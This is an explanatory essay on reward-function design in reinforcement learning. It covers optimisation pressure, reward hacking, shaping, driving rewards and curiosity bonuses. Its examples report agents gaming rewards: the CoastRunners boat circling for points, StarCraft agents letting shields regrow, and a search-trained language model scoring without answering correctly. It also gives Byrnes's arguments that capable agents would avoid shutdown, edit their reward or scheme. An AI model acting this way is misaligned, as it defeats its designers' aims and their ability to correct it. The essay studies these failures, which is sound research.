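# Reward functions under strong optimisation: the limits of game scores, curiosity and empowerment in reinforcement learning

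## Reward functions and optimisation pressure

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. After each action, a short piece of code called the reward function gives the agent a number, the reward, and training changes the agent so that it collects more reward over time. In the 2010s, these agents learned to play Atari video games and the board game Go at a superhuman level. Reinforcement learning is now also part of how language models are trained.

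Designers usually use reward as a proxy for an outcome they want, such as winning a race or delivering a parcel, and they expect the two to rise and fall together. A weak agent may behave well under a reward function while a strong one finds a way of collecting reward that nobody had thought of. The question is therefore which reward functions still produce acceptable behaviour when an agent becomes very good at maximising them.

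### The reinforcement-learning loop

The agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The action changes the environment, the reward function returns a number, and the cycle repeats. Knox illustrates this cycle in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* with a gridworld, a board of cells on which the agent moves one cell at a time.

Suppose a delivery robot works in a corridor of five cells, with a depot full of parcels at one end and a customer's door at the other. A scale lies in front of the door. At each step the robot can move one cell, wait, lift a parcel or put one down, and it can carry only one parcel at a time. The reward is 1 whenever the robot puts a parcel on the scale, and 0 at every other step.

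Training does not push the robot towards the largest next reward but towards the largest *return*, the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ the reward for the next, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. A robot that lifts a parcel, walks four cells, puts the parcel down and walks back earns a reward of 1 every ten steps. With γ = 0.9, its return is 0.9⁵ + 0.9¹⁵ + 0.9²⁵ + …, or about 0.91.

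The designers choose the discount factor γ. If γ is 0.9, a parcel delivered fifty steps from now counts for about 0.005 of a parcel delivered at once, and customers are unlikely to value the two so differently. Knox lists discounting among the ways a reward function can differ from what its designers want.

A *policy*, written π, is the rule the agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes. A *value function* gives the return the agent can expect from a situation if it follows a given policy. In practice, the agent has to learn an estimate of this function. Reward and value are easily confused, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists this mistake first among practical pitfalls. When the robot in the corridor is halfway to the door with a parcel, its reward is 0, but the value of its situation is about 1.24, because a delivery is three steps away and others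 will follow.

### How much the reward decides

Steven Byrnes, who researches the alignment of reinforcement-learning agents, gives an example in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*. He imagines AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself, receiving a reward of +1 for winning at Othello and −1 for losing. Training makes the program increasingly good at winning. If the two rewards are swapped, the same training makes it superhuman at losing, which is a different game with its own strategy.

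Programmers have built something close to this. *This AI is a perpetual loser at Othello, and players love it* (Edogawa, December 2019) describes a program by Takuma Yoshida, who had first meant to write the strongest Othello player he could. Instead, he counted finishing with fewer discs as a success and had the program practise a million times. Within four months of its release, it had won about 4,000 games against human players and lost 1.29 million. A program that moved at random would also lose to most people, but presumably not 99.7% of the time. *Egaroucen* (2021) is a clearer case of a strong player being redirected towards losing. Its developer took an engine that had won a contest for strong Othello programs, made it reduce the number of its own discs, and calls the result the weakest in the world.

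*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a bug that reversed the sign of the reward while a language model was being trained to write text with positive sentiment. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of a penalty for drifting away from natural language. The model therefore wrote fluent text that was as negative as possible, which the paper calls "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

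The reward function gets little attention for something with so much influence. Byrnes estimates that a 300-page textbook spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He exaggerates slightly for effect. The subsection on reward design in Bista's opening chapter takes up no more than a page, although his introductory guide to using the book lists reward design and reward failure among its recurring topics.

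### The true objective and what the agent learns

The *true objective* is what the designers want, whether or not anyone can write it as code. In the corridor, they want different parcels to reach the customer. The code instead rewards the robot for putting parcels down on a scale, which makes it a *proxy reward*. The two diverge as soon as the robot lifts a parcel it has already put down and puts it down again. Repeating this loop earns a reward of 1 every two steps instead of every ten. With γ = 0.9, the loop's return is about 3.11, compared with 0.91 for delivering different parcels, but the customer receives only one parcel.

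*Reward hacking*, or specification gaming, is getting high reward through behaviour that defeats the true objective. In a well-known case, a boat in the video game CoastRunners circles for points instead of finishing the race. Reward hacking can happen even when the designer is careful. Byrnes compares a penalty for lying, which sounds sensible, with a penalty for getting caught lying, which sounds terrible. The two are the same in code, because a penalty can only follow a lie that somebody or something has detected.

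Even if the designers patch the robot's reward so that each parcel's label counts only once, its behaviour can still go wrong for a different reason. If the door stood at the east end in every training run, the robot may have learned that carrying a parcel east is good. It would then stand at the east wall with its parcel even if the designers moved the door to the west end. The reward function correctly gives no reward for this, so the fault lies in what the robot learned. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which the learned value function or policy steers the robot towards something other than the reward in situations unlike training.

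The distinction matters most for agents that plan. Such an agent usually uses its learned value function to judge a plan, because the reward arrives only after it has carried the plan out. In the 2025 essay *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes points out that further training normally corrects a bad estimate, but that for some plans the correction comes too late. His example is a plan to edit the reward function.

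He finds the clearest illustration in people. Someone who has never taken an addictive drug may refuse it in order not to become addicted. The brain's innate reward would favour the drug, the learned value function is against it, and the value function wins. An alcoholic who takes disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, goes further and in effect rewrites the reward. (The comparison assumes that the brain is a reinforcement-learning system, which neuroscientists dispute.)

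"The agent maximises reward" therefore describes the return the agent achieves, not what it wants. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, has argued that trained agents will not come to value their reward signal primarily or for its own sake, because reward reshapes the network rather than giving it a goal. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* accepts a narrower form of this argument but adds, as its title suggests, that the people who build agents look for methods that score highly, whatever the agent cares about. An agent that never thinks about reward can still end up in the lift-and-drop loop if training has reinforced that behaviour often enough.

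### Which rewards

The simplest kind of reward is a score for an outcome, such as a parcel on the scale. Games already have such scores. Designers often add hand-written bonuses for intermediate progress, for example a small reward for each cell nearer the door, because a robot that starts by moving randomly may take a very long time to make its first delivery.

An agent with a *curiosity reward* receives reward for observations that are new to it, that it predicted badly, or that it learned something from. This requires no external score. The robot would receive it for exploring the corridor, but would receive little more once the corridor held no surprises.

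*Empowerment* also does without a score. It measures an agent's influence as the most information, in bits, that its actions can carry into its future observations. If the robot has two steps and can move or wait at each, it can reach any of five cells from the middle of the corridor but only three from an end, so its empowerment is 2.3 bits in the middle and 1.6 bits at an end. A robot rewarded for empowerment would prefer the middle, regardless of the parcel.

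### Four sources of optimisation pressure

*Optimisation pressure* is how hard an agent searches for high return. It can increase in several ways, which do not all affect the same part of the problem.

More training gives the agent more chances to find an unintended way to earn reward. The robot may deliver parcels as intended for a long time before it happens to lift one it has just put down. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar failure in a language model trained to answer questions by searching for sources. The reward included points for searching, for citations that looked well grounded and for the right format, and the model could earn each of these without answering correctly. By training step 1,000, the reward was about 0.50, while the share of exactly correct answers on unseen questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%.

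A robot that plans with a good model of the corridor does not have to find the loop by chance, because it can compare sequences of actions in advance and choose the loop without having tried it. Byrnes thinks that better planning affects what kind of failure occurs as well as how likely it is. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he imagines the same flawed reward under two methods. The weak method, of the kind developers use to adjust language models to human ratings, degenerates into something harmless, such as printing "bean" over and over. The strong method produces an agent that pursues a strange goal intelligently. He bases this on how the algorithms work rather than on an experiment, so it needs experimental support.

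Then there is the horizon, how far ahead the rewards that the agent takes into account reach. If every episode stops after seven steps, the loop is worth nothing, because honest delivery and the loop have each earned exactly 1 by then. With no such limit, the discount factor sets the size of the temptation:

| Discount factor γ | Return from honest delivery | Return from lifting and dropping |
|---|---|---|
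| 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.042 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 3.11 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 47.8 |

At 0.5 the loop is a third better and at 0.99 almost five times better, though nobody has touched the reward function.

A larger set of actions can do the same. Under the patched reward, which counts each label once, honest delivery is the best policy in the corridor, but it stops being the best if the robot can use a label printer.

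Training and planning bring the agent closer to the highest available return, but a longer horizon or new actions change what that return is and how the agent gets it. A reward function can therefore work in one environment however long the agent trains there, and still fail immediately in another.

Nor does the quantity of pressure settle the matter. The difference between 

valuing reward and merely having been shaped by it does not settle it either, since the loop pays the same in both cases. Much depends on where the flaw lies. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares three ways of optimising a language model against an imperfect evaluator: changing its weights, picking the best of several outputs, and revising its prompt. How far a method moves the model from its starting point limits how much harm the evaluator's errors can do, but Wahi shows that this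 distance cannot rank the methods by vulnerability. A small search that can reach the flaw does more damage than a large one that cannot.

### When a reward withstands pressure

A month of correct deliveries is weak evidence that the robot's reward function is well designed, because the robot may not yet have tried lifting a parcel at the door. A better test is to examine the policies that a stronger agent would find.

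*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) gives several definitions of a task, one of which is a set of acceptable policies. A reward function captures such a task if every acceptable policy has a higher value than every unacceptable one. Withstanding optimisation pressure is a weaker requirement. Write V(π) for the expected return of policy π and V* for the highest return that any policy can reach. For a given environment, horizon and set of actions, a reward function withstands pressure if there is some margin ε > 0 such that every policy with V(π) ≥ V* − ε is acceptable. The margin is needed because real agents only come near the optimum. Policies with returns far below V* can be arbitrarily bad, such as one that leaves a robot idle, because more optimisation moves the agent away from them.

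The first reward function in the corridor fails because the loop earns 3.11, while the best acceptable policy earns 0.91. The patched reward function passes at first but fails once the printer is added.

Asking for less can make it possible to write a suitable reward function. Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks have no reward function that captures them if the reward can depend only on the present state and not on the path that led there. Their example is a robot that should go all the way round a grid in either direction. Whether a clockwise move is right depends on which way the robot was already going, which the present state doesn't include. But a designer who would be content with either direction can reward only clockwise moves, and the near-optimal policies will be acceptable.

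They also give a procedure that decides, for any finite environment and task, whether a suitable reward function exists, and constructs one if it does. The procedure requires a complete specification of the environment and the task, which designers can write for a corridor but not for a robot loose in a city. *Specifying Behavior Preference with Tiered Reward Functions* guarantees that, across environments, its rewards lead to policies that no alternative beats at both reaching good states quickly and reliably and staying out of bad ones for longer. This is the right sort of guarantee because it covers the best policies and not only those found so far, but somebody still has to specify which states are good and which are bad.

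### Byrnes's claim

Most reward functions in use today were not chosen to meet any such standard, yet reinforcement learning has had a long run of successes. Byrnes attributes this to what he calls the usual agent debugging loop. Programmers train an agent and watch what it does. If they dislike the result, they switch the agent off, change the reward or the environment, and train again. This works as long as the agent cannot interfere, but an agent good enough at planning in the real world would try to avoid being switched off.

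A reader commenting on *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* adds that programs like AlphaZero succeeded in games that were easy to make unhackable. A reward that suits a game can mislead an agent outside it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes a hypothetical agent that infers its reward from many racing games, where driving off the road carries only a small penalty. The agent then concludes that leaving the road matters little even where the stakes are higher.

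Byrnes holds that existing reward functions are tolerable only because their agents are limited by their environments and their own abilities. This view would be weakened if near-optimal policies for a game score, a curiosity reward or an empowerment reward stayed acceptable as the horizon lengthened and the number of available actions grew, or if failures stopped getting worse as agents improved. If he is right, good behaviour in a game reflects the game's limits, and designers can infer very little from it about what the same reward would produce elsewhere.

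## Game scores and hand-written bonuses

A video game already contains a reward function. Its programmers decided what earns points, and the running total is on the screen. Researchers who wanted one program that could learn many games used the score so they didn't have to write a separate reward for each.

### The score as reward

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues made this approach famous in 2015 with *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. Their agent, the deep Q-network (DQN), used a neural network to estimate the return from each available action. It received only the screen pixels and the score, and it learned to play 49 games for the Atari 2600 console with the same algorithm and settings. On 29 of them it reached more than 75% of a professional games tester's score. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, it learned to dig a tunnel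 at the side so that the ball would bounce around behind the wall.

The researchers also judged the agent by its score. Judging by score makes games convenient benchmarks, but it can hide reward hacking, because an agent that earns points in a way nobody intended gets a better result.

Raw scores caused a technical problem because the size of a learning update depends on the size of the rewards, which varies enormously between games. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) therefore used *reward clipping* when training on its seven games, replacing every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. This made it easier to use one learning rate for all the games, but the agent could no longer tell a large reward from a small one.

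The early Atari agents learned from clipped rewards, which were a proxy for the score, itself a proxy for playing well. In Ms. Pac-Man, a dot is worth 10 points, a cherry is worth 100, and a ghost can be worth 1,600. After clipping, each is worth 1. *Jointly Pre-training with Supervised, Autoencoder, and Value Losses for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the dot and the cherry to explain why clipping can hurt performance. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that an agent trained this way usually maximises how often it scores, not how much. They consider this a good rule of thumb for Atari that does not carry over to other domains. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes clipping as a radical change to the agent's objective.

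Van Hasselt and colleagues avoided clipping by rescaling the quantities the network learns to predict and leaving the rewards unchanged. Overall performance did not suffer, although the agent behaved quite differently in some games. Many later agents, including Agent57, compress their value estimates instead, a method that *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls dominant for unclipped Atari rewards. The compression is roughly a square root, so larger rewards again count for more than smaller ones. A return of 10 becomes about 2.3 and a return of 100 about 9.

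### CoastRunners

An agent that sees the true score can still go wrong, because game designers write scores for people. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, notes that designers may spend years refining a game so that its feedback helps human players improve. Those players already know that the aim of a race is to win and treat points for other things as extras, but an agent has only the score to go on.

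In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well an agent raced, so it included the game in an internal set of racing games for measuring reinforcement-learning agents. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but its score was on average about 20% higher than human players' scores, and higher than any boat could achieve by completing the course normally.

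OpenAI's assumption was reasonable for human players. The targets lie along the route, so anyone trying to finish the race will hit many of them, and a high score is good evidence of good racing. The score is no longer good evidence when the player is not trying to finish. How well it reflects racing also depends on the map. Dharna and colleagues doubt that the boat would have learned to circle forever on a course without the lagoon or with the targets elsewhere, and conclude that a designer cannot judge a reward function without looking at the whole environment.

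### A longer race

A simplified version of the game lets us calculate when circling becomes the better choice. Suppose crossing the finishing line takes 20 steps and earns a single reward of 100. Each lap of the lagoon takes 5 steps and earns a reward of 5, and a boat that enters the lagoon cannot finish.

Without discounting, a boat that finishes scores 100 points regardless of episode length, while a boat that circles averages one point per step. Finishing therefore scores twice as much as circling in a 50-step episode, the same in a 100-step episode, and half as much in a 200-step episode. The best policy changes with episode length, even though the reward function, map and boat stay the same.

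Raising the prize for finishing only moves the problem to longer episodes. With a prize of 1,000, the two policies earn the same reward at 1,000 steps. In general, a loop that gives a reward of r every k steps earns more than a single prize of B once the episode is longer than about kB/r steps, so no finite prize is large enough for every episode length. Letting the boat leave the lagoon would not help much either, because the best policy would then be to circle for as long as possible and cross the line at the last moment.

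With discounting and no time limit, the result is less intuitive:

| Discount factor γ | Return from finishing | Return from circling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 0.95 | 37.7 | 18.0 |
| 0.99 | 82.6 | 98.0 |

With a discount factor of 0.8, the prize for finishing is too far away to count for much. At 0.99, later laps count for so much that they outweigh the prize. Finishing is the best policy only in between, so a designer who happened to test the agent at 0.95 would see it win races.

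Clipping would make finishing much worse than circling, because the prize and each lap would both be worth 1. A circling boat would already have 4 points by the time the other boat reached the finish line.

### The NetHack Challenge

Players win the dungeon game NetHack by fetching an amulet from the depths and escaping with it, which they call ascending. A winning game can take hundreds of thousands of steps. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest that drew 631 submissions, some of them trained agents and others hand-written programs. The organisers ranked entries by number of ascensions, breaking ties by median score and then by mean score. No entry came close to ascending, so the median score decided the ranking.

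The organisers had some reason to trust the score. In a sample of 20,000 human games that ended in ascension, the average was 6.98 million points. But a player can ascend with as few as 12,200 points, and some experts try to ascend with the lowest score possible.

Each game started with a character of a random type, and some types are much weaker than others. A median doesn't depend on how far the better games score above it, so teams concentrated on their weak characters. Several entries stayed on the top levels of the dungeon, where the monsters are less dangerous. Agents that do not explore can easily run out of food, which probably contributed to the many deaths by starvation. Some entries also ended a game early once they had enough points, to save time. The winner's median was 5,300, only a little above what NetHack players consider a beginner's score. Hambro and colleagues concluded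 that many teams had sacrificed progress into the dungeon to raise their scores.

Hand-written programs took the first three places, and Hambro and colleagues call the restriction to the top levels intentional, so in many cases people optimised the score. Dharna and colleagues' account of agents learning to camp near the entrance and kill monsters for points is therefore too simple. The case is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning than CoastRunners, but good evidence about the score, which misled both programmers and learning algorithms. It also shows that putting the true objective first in the ranking has no effect if nobody can reach it.

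### Bonuses for progress

Hambro and colleagues suggested that future contests give credit for achievements along the way. In training, such a bonus is called a *shaping reward*. Without one, a NetHack agent would have almost nothing to learn from, because a beginner almost never ascends (wins the game).

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of simulated battles from 2019, uses such bonuses. Each agent controls one unit, and the agents have to cooperate to defeat an enemy army. Its designers rewarded them for damage to the enemy's hit points or shields. Units of one race, the Protoss, regenerate their shields. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents stopped finishing off these units when they had the chance. They let the shields recover and then shot them down again. (After the designers had patched this, the agents found a way to break the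 simulator.)

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm had run into the same problem in 1998 with an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the agent for getting closer to its destination but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. Like the StarCraft agents, it earned reward for progress, undid the progress without penalty, and earned the reward again.

A bonus can also fail without the agent repeating a loop. Ivaylo Popov and colleagues (2017) wanted a simulated robot arm to place a red block on a blue one, and one of their rewards depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the block upside down, which raised that face about as far as stacking would have and was much easier.

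### Potential-based shaping

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a way to add bonuses without changing which policies are best. The designer chooses a function Φ that gives every state a number, its *potential*, which should be higher the closer the state is to success. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is then

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent receives this in addition to its original reward. Discounting each bonus in the usual way, the total over three steps is

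[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The terms for s₁ and s₂ cancel. Over T steps, the terms for all the states between the first and the last cancel in the same way, so the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) whichever states the agent visits in between.

The cells in the delivery robot's corridor are numbered from 0 at the depot to 4 at the door, and the potential is the cell number. Without discounting, a step towards the door earns 1 and a step back loses 1, so pacing to and fro earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, stepping from cell 2 to cell 3 earns 0.7 and stepping back loses 1.2, for a discounted total of −0.38. Waiting on cell 2 for two steps gives the same total, so pacing is no better than standing still.

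If the robot never stops, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks towards 0 and the total bonus approaches −Φ(s₀), whatever the robot does. Each policy's return changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies, including which one is best, stays the same. If episodes end, the designer has to set the potential of the final state to 0, or the robot can gain by being in a high-potential cell when time runs out.

Potential-based shaping would also have removed the shield exploit. If the potential had been the negative of the enemy's total hit points and shields, the agents would have lost reward for every point of shield that grew back.

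However, potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the original reward whether or not that reward is good. Under the robot's first reward, with γ = 0.9, the lift-and-drop loop was worth 3.11 and proper delivery was worth 0.91. Shaping changes both values by the same amount, so the loop is still worth 2.20 more. The bonus may even help the robot discover the loop sooner by drawing it towards the scale.

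Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a simulated cleaning robot on a grid of 25 cells, four of which were dirty. The robot could carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug. Its reward came from a sensor that counted the cells that didn't look dirty, and Osei added potential-based shaping to guide the robot to the dirt and the bin. After 500 episodes, the sensor read 23 out of a possible 24, but the robot had delivered no dirt to the bin.

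In a second version, Osei penalised the robot for covering dirt or still holding it at the end, and drew half of each training batch from demonstrations of genuine cleaning. The robot then delivered two of the four pieces. Both penalties target exploits that Osei already knew about. The study is small and uses one layout, and some of its figures are hard to reconcile. The sensor reading rises by 2 for one robot and by 3 for the other, although both finish at 23. Still, the main result matches the proof's prediction.

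Google DeepMind (2020) treats the targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward that is not potential-based. The game's score did not directly reward progress around the course, so a designer would have to write a reward for finishing before applying the 1999 result.

### Eight checks on driving rewards

Mistakes of this kind are common outside games too. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train self-driving cars, nearly all of them in simulation or on small test problems rather than 

 

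| Check | What to look for | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Reward for a way of driving instead of its outcome | Shaping in 13 of 19 papers |
| Order of preference | More reward for a drive that people consider worse | 7 of 9 rewards rank a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | Acceptance of more risk than people accept | All 9 rewards accept more crashes than a drunk teenager causes |
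| Loopholes | Bad habits in trained agents that the reward encourages | No drastic case, but one car always keeps to the middle of the track |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but earn nothing, such as comfort | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms for one outcome, such as collisions and repair costs | No count |
| Trial and error | Tuning the reward until the agent behaves well | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
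| Incomplete description | Missing details, such as the discount factor | 9 of 10 papers |

The shaping rewards encouraged habits such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. These habits are usually sensible, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Eight of the closely studied papers used shaping, and none separated it from the true reward or discussed whether it was safe.

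For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. The third adds a successful trip and asks what probability of success, p, would make setting off exactly as good as staying parked:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Suppose a reward function gives 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −90 for crashing. The break-even probability of arriving safely, p, is then 0.9, because nine successful trips make up for one crash. If each trip is one kilometre long and crashes happen halfway through on average, driving scores higher than parking whenever the car covers more than 9.5 kilometres per crash. No passenger would accept that crash rate, even though the penalty is nine times the size of the reward.

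Under the strictest of the nine published rewards, a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 would be rated acceptable. The crash rate for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where real safety standards do not apply. The gap is so wide that neither point changes the conclusion much.

One practical argument for a mild crash penalty is that a beginner may learn not to move at all if the penalty is too large. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper level as the car's driving improves. A penalty that stays small becomes less appropriate as the driving gets better.

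Knox and colleagues suggest that they found no drastic loopholes because designers who work by trial and error notice when an agent exploits a loophole and adjust the reward until it stops. But they also suspect that designers train the final agent for longer than the agents used for tuning. If so, the reward comes under more optimisation pressure in use than during design.

### Trial and error in the laboratory

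Booth, Knox and colleagues tested this way of working in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). They used a gridworld called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The true objective is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible not hungry. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

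The researchers recruited 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, and gave each an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings. They then calculated a near-optimal policy for each person's reward function and compared it with the best policy for the true objective, which is a harder test than watching a partly trained agent. When the food and water were close together, 83% of the reward functions passed, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners.

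The main cause was that participants misunderstood what the four numbers do. Most (83%) rated how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The order seems plausible, but the best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever, the same kind of failure as the boat in the lagoon. The agent earns 0.3 at every step there, while walking to the food risks a run of −1s.

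Shaping was unnecessary, since every available algorithm could learn from a reward of 1 for each step without hunger. Still, 97% of the participants used shaping.

Booth and colleagues also found that people fit their rewards to one algorithm. Twenty-two participants had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had discarded a reward function that did much better than the submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. One person's discarded function reached a cumulative score of 138,092 with the DDQN algorithm, compared with 1,031 for the function they submitted.

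A larger computer experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained agents on 5,196 reward functions with different discount factors and ranked the functions by how well the agents met the true objective during training. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship. Knowing that a reward function was excellent at one discount factor would therefore have given a designer little idea of how it would do at the other. These scores depend partly on how long an agent takes to learn, so a low score does not prove that the best policy under that reward function is wrong.

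Hungry Thirsty is a single small task, and participants had only an hour. The first 12 also had a larger grid, which the researchers replaced after watching them struggle. But participants knew the true objective exactly and could have used it as the reward, while designers of driving rewards have no such formula.

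## Curiosity rewards

To reward progress, a designer must know what progress looks like, and working that out can be as hard as the task itself. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, give the example of a maze. A bonus for getting closer to the exit should follow the shortest path, but computing that path already solves the maze. Curiosity rewards avoid this problem because they depend only on what the agent has seen and how well it predicted it, so a programmer can try the same reward in any environment.

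### Nothing to learn from

An agent improves by comparing actions that led to more reward with actions that led to less, so it has nothing to compare until it earns its first reward. If a door opens only after 20 correct moves in a row, with four options for each move, an agent that moves at random will open it about once in a trillion attempts.

The standard test of this problem is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, whose first level has 24 rooms with traps, keys and locked doors. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) reports that a random agent finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. A standard learning algorithm with no bonus averaged about 2,500 points, roughly half the average human score. It scored zero in Venture, another Atari game.

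The usual remedy is to add a bonus i to the task reward e, so that the agent receives

r = e + i

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested a curiosity bonus in a simulated maze of nine rooms, where the only task reward was 1 for reaching the last room. An agent with the bonus typically learned to reach that room every time, while an agent without it did not reach the room in any trial.

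### Counting visits

The simplest bonus depends on how often the agent has been in a state before. If n(s) is the number of visits to state s, a common choice is

i = 1/√n(s)

In the delivery robot's corridor, the robot earns a bonus of 1 for its first visit to a cell, 0.5 for its fourth and 0.1 for its hundredth. After 500 steps spread evenly over the five cells, it earns about 0.1 for each further step in the corridor, but would earn 1 for going through a door into a room it has never entered. Some researchers use 1/n(s), which falls to 0.01 by the hundredth visit. Both bonuses shrink with repeated visits, so the task reward eventually determines what the robot does.

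Counting breaks down when the agent sees images, because it rarely sees exactly the same image twice and so every image looks new. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) replaces the count with a *pseudo-count*, which comes from a model that estimates how probable each image is. Let ρ be the probability the model gives an image just before training on it, and ρ′ the probability just after. If these were plain frequencies, with N earlier sightings among n images, then ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1). Eliminating n gives

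N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

If training on the image raises its probability from 2% to 2.97%, the pseudo-count is 2. If the probability only rises to 2.02%, the pseudo-count is about 98, because the model had little left to learn about the image. An image the agent has never seen can also have a pseudo-count above zero if it resembles others. The formula therefore measures an image's novelty by how much the model learns from it.

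### Prediction error in learned features

Another approach rewards the agent for errors in predicting what it will see next. These errors should be largest where it has little experience. But an agent that predicts every pixel will also be wrong about things that don't matter. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent can never predict where each leaf will be, so it keeps getting rewarded for watching them.

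Their solution is to predict a short summary of the image instead, and to train the summary so that it leaves out the leaves. The method has three parts:

1. A neural network φ turns each observation s into a list of numbers, its *features* φ(s).
2. An inverse model looks at the features before and after a step and guesses which action the agent took. Training φ to make this guess easier gives the network a reason to encode whatever the agent's actions change, and no reason to encode the leaves.
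3. A forward model takes the present features and the action and predicts the next features, φ̂(s′).

The reward is the forward model's squared error, scaled by a constant η:

i = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Suppose there are two features and η is 1. If the forward model predicts (0.2, 0.9) and the result is (0.5, 0.5), the squared differences are 0.09 and 0.16, and the reward is half their sum, 0.125. Once the agent has repeated the action often enough to predict the result, the reward drops to 0.

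Pathak and colleagues want the features to include anything that can affect the agent, such as a car driven by someone else. The features may leave such things out, because the network is trained only to recognise the agent's own actions, and the other car may not help with that. The large-scale study lists this as a possible weakness of the method.

### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues' random network distillation asks the agent to predict something much simpler than the future. The programmer creates a *target network* f with random weights and never trains it. A second network, the *predictor* f̂, learns to reproduce the target's output for each observation x the agent encounters. The bonus is the predictor's error:

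i = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The target's output, which has no meaning in itself, is useful because the predictor will reproduce it well for observations like those it has trained on and poorly for others.

Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too few similar examples, randomness in what is being predicted, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and training that fails to find the best model. Only a lack of examples indicates novelty. Their method removes the errors caused by randomness and by an inadequate model, because the target always gives the same output for the same observation and the predictor can have a similar design to the target.

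The method relies on a predictor that generalises imperfectly. A powerful enough learning algorithm might recover the target network, and the bonus would then disappear even in unfamiliar states because the predictor would make no errors. Ordinary training did not recover the target network in a test with images of handwritten digits, and the error on a digit fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose.

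Trained on the curiosity bonus alone, one agent found 21 of the 24 rooms in Montezuma's Revenge. With both the bonus and the game score, agents averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for people, and the best agent often found 22 rooms. The researchers let the curiosity return continue after the player ran out of lives, so that the agent would take risks to see something new. They ended the score return at that point, because otherwise the agent could have learned to collect an easy reward near the start, lose on purpose and collect it again.

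Once an agent had collected all the points it could get reliably, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a rolling skull and stepped in and out between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that the agent rarely experiences such moments because they are hard to survive, so the predictor still predicts them poorly.

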